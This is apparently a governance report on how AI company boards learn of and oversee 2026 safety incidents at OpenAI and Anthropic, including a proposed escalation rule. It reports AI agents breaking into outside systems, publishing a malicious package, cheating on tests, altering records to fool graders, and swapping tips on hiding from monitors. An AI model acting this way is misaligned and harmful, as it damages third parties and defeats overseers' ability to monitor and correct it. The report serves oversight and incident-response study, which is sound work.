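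### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week they wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, warning that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

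Their jobs are part of why the committee should care. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, the documents its new reviews depend on. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that monitors can spot a model planning something it shouldn't. Balesni was also trying to get rival companies to agree on limits that would keep that reasoning readable.

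The letter gives one side of the dispute and mentions the accusations mainly to deny them. The three denied leaking information for a press article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni believed that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, under policies that were still taking shape. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

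None of this settles whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who passes secrets to outsiders, and people who lose their jobs tend to describe their own conduct favorably. But the committee can easily check some of the claims. Balesni wrote that he had coordinated his work with board members and top executives, so directors can ask each other whether he did. The IT department should have a record of Wang's requests.

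The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor models, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. In November OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would become embedded assessors, though some researchers called their access too narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

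The public terms don't clearly give the committee any role in such dismissals. The two attorneys general didn't ask for anything like the protection against dismissal that Meta's compliance officers have. Dismissing the people who write safety cases is arguably an action "relating to safety and security", which the committee must approve, but that again depends on the unpublished contract.

Requiring the committee to approve every dismissal would involve it too much in personnel matters. It would be more sensible to protect a few senior posts, as Meta's order does, and to require management to tell the committee whenever a safety or security employee below that level is dismissed or resigns. A committee member could then speak to the person privately, so that directors could hear any criticism before it was published. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, also left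 that autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company fixed safety problems only after they appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

### Who would answer to public shareholders

OpenAI had been expected to go public sooner. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering a delay because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation. In November, when asked whether OpenAI would be ready in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I think so" (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

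People who bought the shares wouldn't choose the company's directors, because the Foundation has the sole power to appoint them for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, but California's memorandum doesn't call that power exclusive, so other shareholders might have some part in removals. Only the Foundation's board would vote on who sits on the safety committee.

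If a safety failure damaged the company, shareholders could bring an oversight claim against its directors, as Boeing's shareholders did. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could be defendants as long as they sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano, the two people most clearly responsible for independent safety oversight, probably couldn't be. Kolter, who chairs the committee, only observes the company's meetings, and an observer doesn't normally owe a director's duties. The same would apply to Christiano. Both answer to the Foundation and its mission, which the attorneys general can hold them to.

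The terms deliberately keep the committee from answering to shareholders, because that would put it under pressure to weigh a delay against the share price. But shareholders would also have no way to replace a committee that was too timid, even though its mistakes would cost them money.

The company's directors would still have their own oversight duty, and they couldn't safely assume that the Foundation's committee was fulfilling it. In the Blue Bell case, the court looked for a system that brought safety problems to the company's own board. OpenAI's formal arrangements instead send information from the company to the Foundation's committee. Kolter may attend the company's meetings and receive its papers, but the attorneys general's terms don't require his committee to report back. Directors who sit on both boards can pass on what they hear, but that kind of informal arrangement failed at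 SolarWinds.

Committees could also overlook a security problem if each assumes another is handling it. The memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but in September Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that it existed. At any AI company, a theft of model weights can concern both a safety committee and an audit committee, but at OpenAI these committees would belong to different boards.

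A shareholder who thought OpenAI had been too cautious would have a weak case, because the company's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. The directors could cite the charter to defend an expensive delay. How often they can put shareholders' interests aside depends largely on which decisions count as safety and security, and OpenAI hasn't publicly defined the phrase.

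On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of testing its models without proper safeguards. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the defendants include the Foundation as well as the company. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The case could force the defendants to hand over documents, which may reveal more about what the committee knew than OpenAI has volunteered.

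The delay gives the Foundation time to settle these matters while it still has the most influence. Certain changes that a listing could involve, such as creating most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors, need the Foundation's written approval. It could give that approval on condition that the company publishes the contract with the committee, states that the contract survives the listing, and puts a regular report from the committee on the agenda of the company's board. The company's directors could still agree to all this after a listing, but they would have to explain to new shareholders why they were accepting limits that weren't in the prospectus.

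## OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026: who was told, and when

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can use its powers only if someone tells it about a problem in time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software, broke into the systems of two outside organisations. These were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In both cases, agents that couldn't complete a task by permitted means found and exploited security flaws.

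Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency.

### The two cases by date

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put these messages in chronological order.

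| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training get onto the internet through an internal software server | An internal OpenAI team, at around that time |
| June 18 | An agent opens non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal | Nobody |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | On-call staff |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software server | Security staff; the maker of the server software hears of the flaw on July 6 |
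| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announces it on July 16 |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | Hugging Face, the same day; the public on July 21 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | Staff at OpenAI |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | The agency's security team, on September 11 |
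| September 19 | | The Australian prime minister's office |

The portal breach happened on June 18 in the United States, when it was early on June 19 in Canberra. OpenAI notified the Australian government about 83 days later. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notification.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. Agents had created the board by leaving notes for each other on the server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI's published accounts do not identify the team or the people it informed.

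On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

On July 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins and closed the flaws they knew about. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again the next day.

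Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed these signs or failed to act on them. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, since security teams deal with many alerts, and OpenAI hasn't published how many others it was handling that month. But the July 5 finding was hard to mistake for noise, and staff took it seriously. They rebuilt the server and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw within a day.

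OpenAI seems to have treated the incident as a server flaw it could repair, rather than a problem with agents that kept attacking servers. It now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories for safety or security incidents. At Uber, calling a data theft a bug bounty payment kept it from people who should have heard about it. The same could have happened at OpenAI without anyone hiding anything, because a software flaw goes to the software's maker and the infrastructure team, and neither has a reason to tell a director.

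### What nobody was monitoring

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began. The company had also switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions for those tests, which measured what the models could do without them.

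Each choice is defensible, but together they left the company's most dangerous tests with the least supervision. A director without technical training could have found this by asking for a list of the tests that ran with reduced safeguards and the monitors that covered each one.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That figure is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different.

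On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack on Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its own agents' link to the breach on July 19, while investigating an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network. Staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

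### Who could stop the work

On June 27, the staff on call effectively had to decide whether to stop the test. It isn't public who approved the restart on July 7. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that the old rules didn't settle these questions.

After deciding to stop the models, OpenAI also took days to do it. It blocked the hacking test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. A company that can't quickly list the copies of a model and where they run can't be sure that it has stopped them all. A committee should ask for that list, and for the result of a practice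 shutdown, before it has to order a real one.

### What is known about the board's part

OpenAI mentioned the Safety and Security Committee once in its technical report, near the end, and described it as providing "independent Board-level oversight". The company also wrote that the investigation and the fixes had gone through its safety governance processes, and that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. It didn't say when Kolter or any other director first heard about the attack, or whether the committee had known about the administrator compromise on July 5 or the decision to resume testing.

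The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have heard promptly and asked good questions without the public knowing. Publishing only the date it heard would show whether the reporting line worked.

The independent investigation doesn't establish this either. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, used the message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats.

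The investigators could publish freely on the central points, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, and Greenblatt (2026) gave the same dates for the period OpenAI had defined. The version on Redwood's website lists the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. If the narrower dates are right, the period under review began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out all three warnings.

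The investigation was also limited to the agents' behaviour and did not examine the conduct of OpenAI's staff. That was a sensible choice for researchers who study models, and six days would not have been enough for both. A board that wants to know why a warning didn't reach it needs a different inquiry, based on interviews with the on-call staff and their managers and on the messages they sent at the time. METR has since urged broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff.

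### The delay in telling Australia

The agent that breached the Medicare portal was looking for public data on government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The agent read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

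OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and its security team had recorded it by August 12. Two weeks later, the company published its detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. In that post, it promised to keep sharing what it learned but did not mention Australia.

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reported that the breach didn't come up when Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it. Either news of an intrusion into a foreign government's system had failed to reach the chief executive in almost three weeks, or he knew and passed up the easiest opportunity to disclose it. A director would need to know which had happened, because they are very different failures.

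OpenAI finally emailed the agency's public address for reporting security flaws at 2.42 am Canberra time on September 10. The company described the matter as a vulnerability that one of its models had identified, and offered to brief the agency's security team. The agency checked that inbox once a day. Its staff opened the email on the afternoon of September 11, began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of it on September 19.

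Australia was responsible for some of that delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would also investigate why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The wording of the email probably contributed too. The agency handled it as a report of a possible flaw because OpenAI had described it that way. An official who read that an OpenAI agent had broken in and copied files would have had more reason to phone a minister.

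Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. OpenAI also said it should have shared its preliminary findings. It could have called the agency with what it knew and corrected the details later, roughly as it had done with Hugging Face, which it told on the day it made the connection. There is a case for checking first, since a review of billions of runs will produce false alarms, and wrongly claiming to have hacked a government would cause trouble.

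### The wiki and the promise of a disclosure framework

A third case came to light without OpenAI's help on September 4, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with internet addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. This circumstantial evidence suggests that somebody at the company noticed and intervened without disclosing the incident.

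The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. It promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that the company said the industry lacked a clear standard for this. That was true, but OpenAI could have told the wiki's moderators, who had been deleting the posts since June, without waiting for a standard.

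A disclosure framework covers what the public learns and when, but it doesn't ensure that directors hear first. At a company that publishes quickly but has no internal escalation rule, directors might learn of an incident from the company's blog.

### OpenAI's new monitoring and stopping rules

OpenAI held back its largest training run in August. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires its reasoning monitors during all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. For Astra-class models, it also requires the monitors during any other use with tools.

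OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff meet both limits, they would normally stop a dangerous run within about an hour. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several groups of servers, so a response within an hour would have made a large difference.

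The new rule also lets a test continue only if somebody can show that it is safe, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. A lot still depends on the person paged. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns for when nobody responds, but hadn't finished them in August.

Monitors can fail too, and agents may have a reason to interfere with them. OpenAI found that agents in the July tests had tried to erase or alter records to fool the automatic scoring, but that the logs its monitors read were unaffected. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, warns that agents have weakened their own monitors before. A company should therefore treat a monitor that stops working during a test as an incident, even if nothing else seems wrong.

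OpenAI also plans a protocol for escalating cases of misalignment, with severity levels, a list of the teams that must respond, and clearer authority to pause work or approve a restart. As described in August, the protocol covers staff and sets no deadline for telling a board member.

### Legal deadlines

Reporting laws for AI developers would have done little in either case. Besides the 24-hour alert for imminent danger, California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The definition is narrow. It covers:

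- deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

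The Medicare breach fits none of these. The Hugging Face attack might fit the last one, since agents tried to fool a test's grader, but OpenAI could argue that they were not deceiving the company's monitoring. If the Medicare breach had counted, the 15 days would have ended on August 27, two weeks before the email to Australia.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is close to California's.

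The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet, is better suited to such cases. Developers who sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Under the five-day limit, a report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due by July 25, four days after OpenAI went public, and a report on the Medicare incident by August 17. It is uncertain whether the code covers a breach outside Europe by a model that OpenAI was only using internally.

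These reports go to the state or to the EU's AI Office, so a company could meet every deadline without telling Services Australia. The rules also set no deadline for telling directors. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a material cyberattack within four business days, but that rule is for investors, and OpenAI isn't listed. The reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors less has longer to report.

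### The agencies' practices of October 16

On October 16, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is most useful to a board for its definition of a control incident, an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight. The company's system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyberattack. A near-miss stops short of this but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition doesn't require injury, so it would have included the Medicare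 breach.

It would also have included the administrator compromise that responders found on July 5. The practices would then have required much more before the tests resumed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and that senior leadership should be satisfied with the risk. On July 7 the reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests, so a leader who asked for that check would have found the gap four days before the attack began. The agencies also recommend shutdown policies for when monitors fail or are tampered with.

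The practices are weaker on telling outsiders. They advise companies to meet their legal reporting duties, share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Mitiga's co-founder objected that the document is written mainly for companies that train or test agents, not for the victims. His company sells security services, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the Medicare case supports his objection.

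### An escalation rule

A board could close most of these gaps with a one-page rule. The rule would classify incidents by what the agent did, since the on-call staff's estimate of seriousness was wrong in June. The reporting deadline would run from when an employee or a monitor first has evidence, not from the end of an investigation. The rule would also name a director to be informed, because a duty to inform "the board" lets everyone assume that someone else has done it. At OpenAI, the natural choice would be Kolter, with Taylor, the chair of both boards, as his substitute.

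| Level | What happened | Kolter hears within | What else must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to get round a security restriction and fails | 30 days, in a monthly list | Staff record it |
| 2 | An agent gets round a restriction inside the company, or a required monitor is off | 72 hours | The run stops; the security chief must agree to a restart |
| 3 | An agent enters or changes an outsider's system without permission | 24 hours | The run stops; the company tells the system's owner within 72 hours; the committee must agree to a restart |
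| 4 | An attack on an outsider is still under way, model weights have left the company, or someone could get hurt | 4 hours | Every run of that model stops; the company tells the owner at once and the authorities within 24 hours; the committee must agree to a restart |

The 24-hour limit is taken from Boeing's, and the 72-hour limit from New York's deadline for telling the state. The four-hour limit lets a director hear of an incident before the company has to alert the authorities, which California requires within 24 hours when lives are at risk.

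Three further provisions would make the rule harder to evade. After a second Level 2 event within 90 days, a restart would need the committee's consent as well as the security chief's. Any employee could raise an incident's level, but lowering it would take both the security chief and the head of safety. Both would also have to report to Kolter directly, so that no one person, including the chief executive, could keep the news from him by staying silent.

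The Medicare breach is a Level 3 event. OpenAI's security team recorded it no later than August 12, so under the rule Kolter would have heard by August 13 and Services Australia by August 15. That is 26 days before the actual email and more than two weeks before Altman met the deputy prime minister. August 15 was a Saturday, when an email to a public inbox might have sat unread. The rule should therefore count an outside organization as informed only when a responsible person there has replied. If nobody replied within a day, OpenAI would have to phone the government's national cybersecurity office.

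This would still have left Australia unaware for 58 days, including the 55 before OpenAI recorded the breach. Only monitoring can shorten those 55 days. If a monitor had caught the agent on June 18 and staff had followed the new 30-minute limits, they would have stopped it within about an hour. Kolter would have known by June 19, and the agency by June 21. Today's monitoring requirement would cover the same agent only if its model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

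In the Hugging Face case, Kolter would have heard by May 29 that an agent had reached the internet. The June 27 alert would have been the second Level 2 event in 90 days, so the tests could not have continued without the committee's consent. The committee might have consented, especially after the server's repair in July, but it would at least have had to ask what would happen if the agents found another flaw and whether anyone was monitoring them.

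Serious agent incidents appear to be few enough that reporting them urgently would not overwhelm directors. The rule would have to leave out ordinary cheating, such as looking up answers online when a test forbids it, because that is common. Mitiga's co-founder counted about 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He estimates the true number at over 80. If half of those also reached an outside party, each company's directors would have received perhaps ten urgent calls on average. A company whose directors were getting many more would have a good reason to slow its testing.

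## Anthropic's release errors and test incidents in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic twice published internal material by mistake. In July it discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations from a test environment that should have been offline. OpenAI's agents had to break through a server to attack Hugging Face, whereas the openings at Anthropic already existed. Because these failures were ordinary, they are useful for judging how well a company's everyday controls work.

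### How a release works

Release engineering divides the work of publishing software into steps, partly so that a later step can catch a mistake made in an earlier one. A careful company would follow roughly this order:

1. Build: engineers write source code that people can read, and a program converts it into the version that customers' computers run. If the company keeps its source code secret, the program also compresses and scrambles it.
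2. Package: another program collects the finished files into an archive with a version number. A settings file determines which files go in.
3. Automated checks: software tests whether the new version works and scans the archive for things that shouldn't leave the company, such as passwords.
4. Approval: a second person compares the archive with the previous one and agrees to publish it.
5. Staged publication: the company gives the version to its own staff first, then to a few customers, then to everyone.
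6. Withdrawal: if something is wrong, the company removes the version, moves customers back to the previous one and replaces any password that got out.

One person's error can most easily publish a secret at the packaging step. If the settings file lists what to leave out, any file someone forgets to list goes to every customer, and nobody notices because the product still works. Listing what to include is safer, because a forgotten file stays inside the company and at worst the product doesn't work. The automated checks and the approval should catch a file included by mistake, but they can't if an engineer can publish straight from a laptop.

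Staged publication helps less with secrets than with bugs. If a faulty version goes to 1% of customers, the other 99% never see the fault, but a secret is out as soon as one customer copies it. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall a file that someone has downloaded.

### The exposures of March 2026

On March 26, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files in the system that stored content for its website. Anyone who knew how to query the system could get the files without logging in, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026). Many were discarded images and logos. Others described Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered its most capable yet, and a private retreat for European chief executives. The title of one image referred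 to an employee's parental leave.

The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Anthropic blamed human error in the configuration and said the drafts didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents. The drafts were commercially sensitive, but the website had none of the protection that a software release would normally get.

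Five days later Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found a source map in version 2.1.88. Anthropic had published that version on npm, a public registry for software packages. A source map is a debugging file that can be used to turn scrambled code back into the original. With it, anyone could read nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

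VentureBeat (2026) reported that Shou announced the discovery by 4.23 am New York time on March 31 and that developers copied the code within hours. Anthropic removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic published the version on March 30 or March 31, perhaps only because of time zones.

Anthropic said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, and the package didn't contain the model's weights. But the code showed competitors how Anthropic had built the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and restrictions. It also revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

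A second control may have failed. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code* reported that one of the GitHub copies carried a claim that the source map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, the storage should have blocked strangers from downloading the archive even when they had its address.

### Slips or failures of control

Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Human error probably explains how the file got into the package, but not why nothing stopped it from being released. A company that publishes software constantly can expect people to make mistakes, and it has automated checks and approvals to catch them.

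Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). If Anthropic is right, directors should worry more. They could have a shortcut blocked, but if the safeguards ran as intended and still let through a debugging file of almost 60 megabytes, they had a gap that testing had not found.

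A similar error had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Scanning each package for source maps is simple to automate, and would have been an obvious precaution after the first leak. In 2026 Anthropic promised measures to prevent another leak, and its directors had good reason to ask what the company had changed after the first one.

More experienced companies have made the same mistake. In late 2025 Apple published a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. This is a fair reason not to blame the engineer, but it doesn't excuse the missing check, since automated checks are most useful against common, predictable mistakes.

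Describing such a leak as "not a security breach" could also affect who is told about it, as Uber's bug bounty label did. If staff must report breaches to the board but not packaging errors, directors may learn from the press that the company has leaked its source code. The list of events staff must report should therefore include any accidental publication of internal code, unreleased plans or personal data, whatever the cause.

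### The tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of them, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. They ran without the safeguards included in the versions customers use.

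Irregular, an outside testing partner, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other and neither had checked.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop the attack for that reason.

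Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

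The earliest cases dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks when the review began on July 23. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the cases might have gone undetected much longer.

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, identified the three cases on the second, and notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations on Monday, July 27. These notifications came about three days after discovery, while OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. They would roughly meet the 72-hour limit in the escalation rule suggested for OpenAI, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its account on July 30.

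Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1% would have missed all six about 94% of the time. Directors who heard that staff regularly reviewed test transcripts could have been reassured by a check that had little chance of finding the problem.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this view a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

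Anthropic also admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The July and March cases share this weakness, since in each one staff misconfigured something and no second control worked. Each case was a slip, but directors who treated them as unrelated accidents would miss the gap in control.

### The August response

On August 31, Anthropic said it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks models train on, for several weeks, and some were still on hold.

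Anthropic had restarted the cybersecurity tests with a classifier, a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now commit to several practices:

- verify before every test that the environment is sealed
- have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real test starts
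- confirm that each challenge is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another one
- give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment

These rules closely fit the July failures but may not cover the next failure as well. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking that the environment was sealed wouldn't have helped.

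Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented this as part of the August response, but according to Anthropic's own post, the effort began in early April, more than three months before the company discovered the July cases, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. It started just after the two March exposures, though the reasons Anthropic gave were that Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that the company's staff were using far more AI agents. Anthropic acknowledged that the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

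Still, the April effort is evidence that Anthropic's security staff have influence. The security team directed it, and it took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. A security chief who could only advise product managers would have struggled to arrange that. Anthropic didn't say who authorised the effort or whether the directors were involved.

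People can also weaken a good control by overriding it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use.

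Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 disclosed more test failures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that four models had reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, again after a testing partner had left internet access on. One model, given an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system and saw an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

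Directors should ask when those sessions took place and what went wrong. If the sessions came before the July review, the review missed them or didn't cover them. If they came after August, the new rules failed or a partner didn't follow them.

It isn't public when the directors learned of any of these cases, and Anthropic didn't mention its board in either post. The directors presumably knew by October 26, since a majority of them must sign the registration statement that contains the prospectus. But a director who first read about the July break-ins in a draft prospectus would have been too late to influence the response.

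### What a board should count

The number of serious leaks in the past year is the simplest figure to give directors, but it is a poor guide to the risk of each release. Suppose a company publishes 700 releases a year, about two a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak in the year is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. If the chance per release is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak in the year falls to about 7%.

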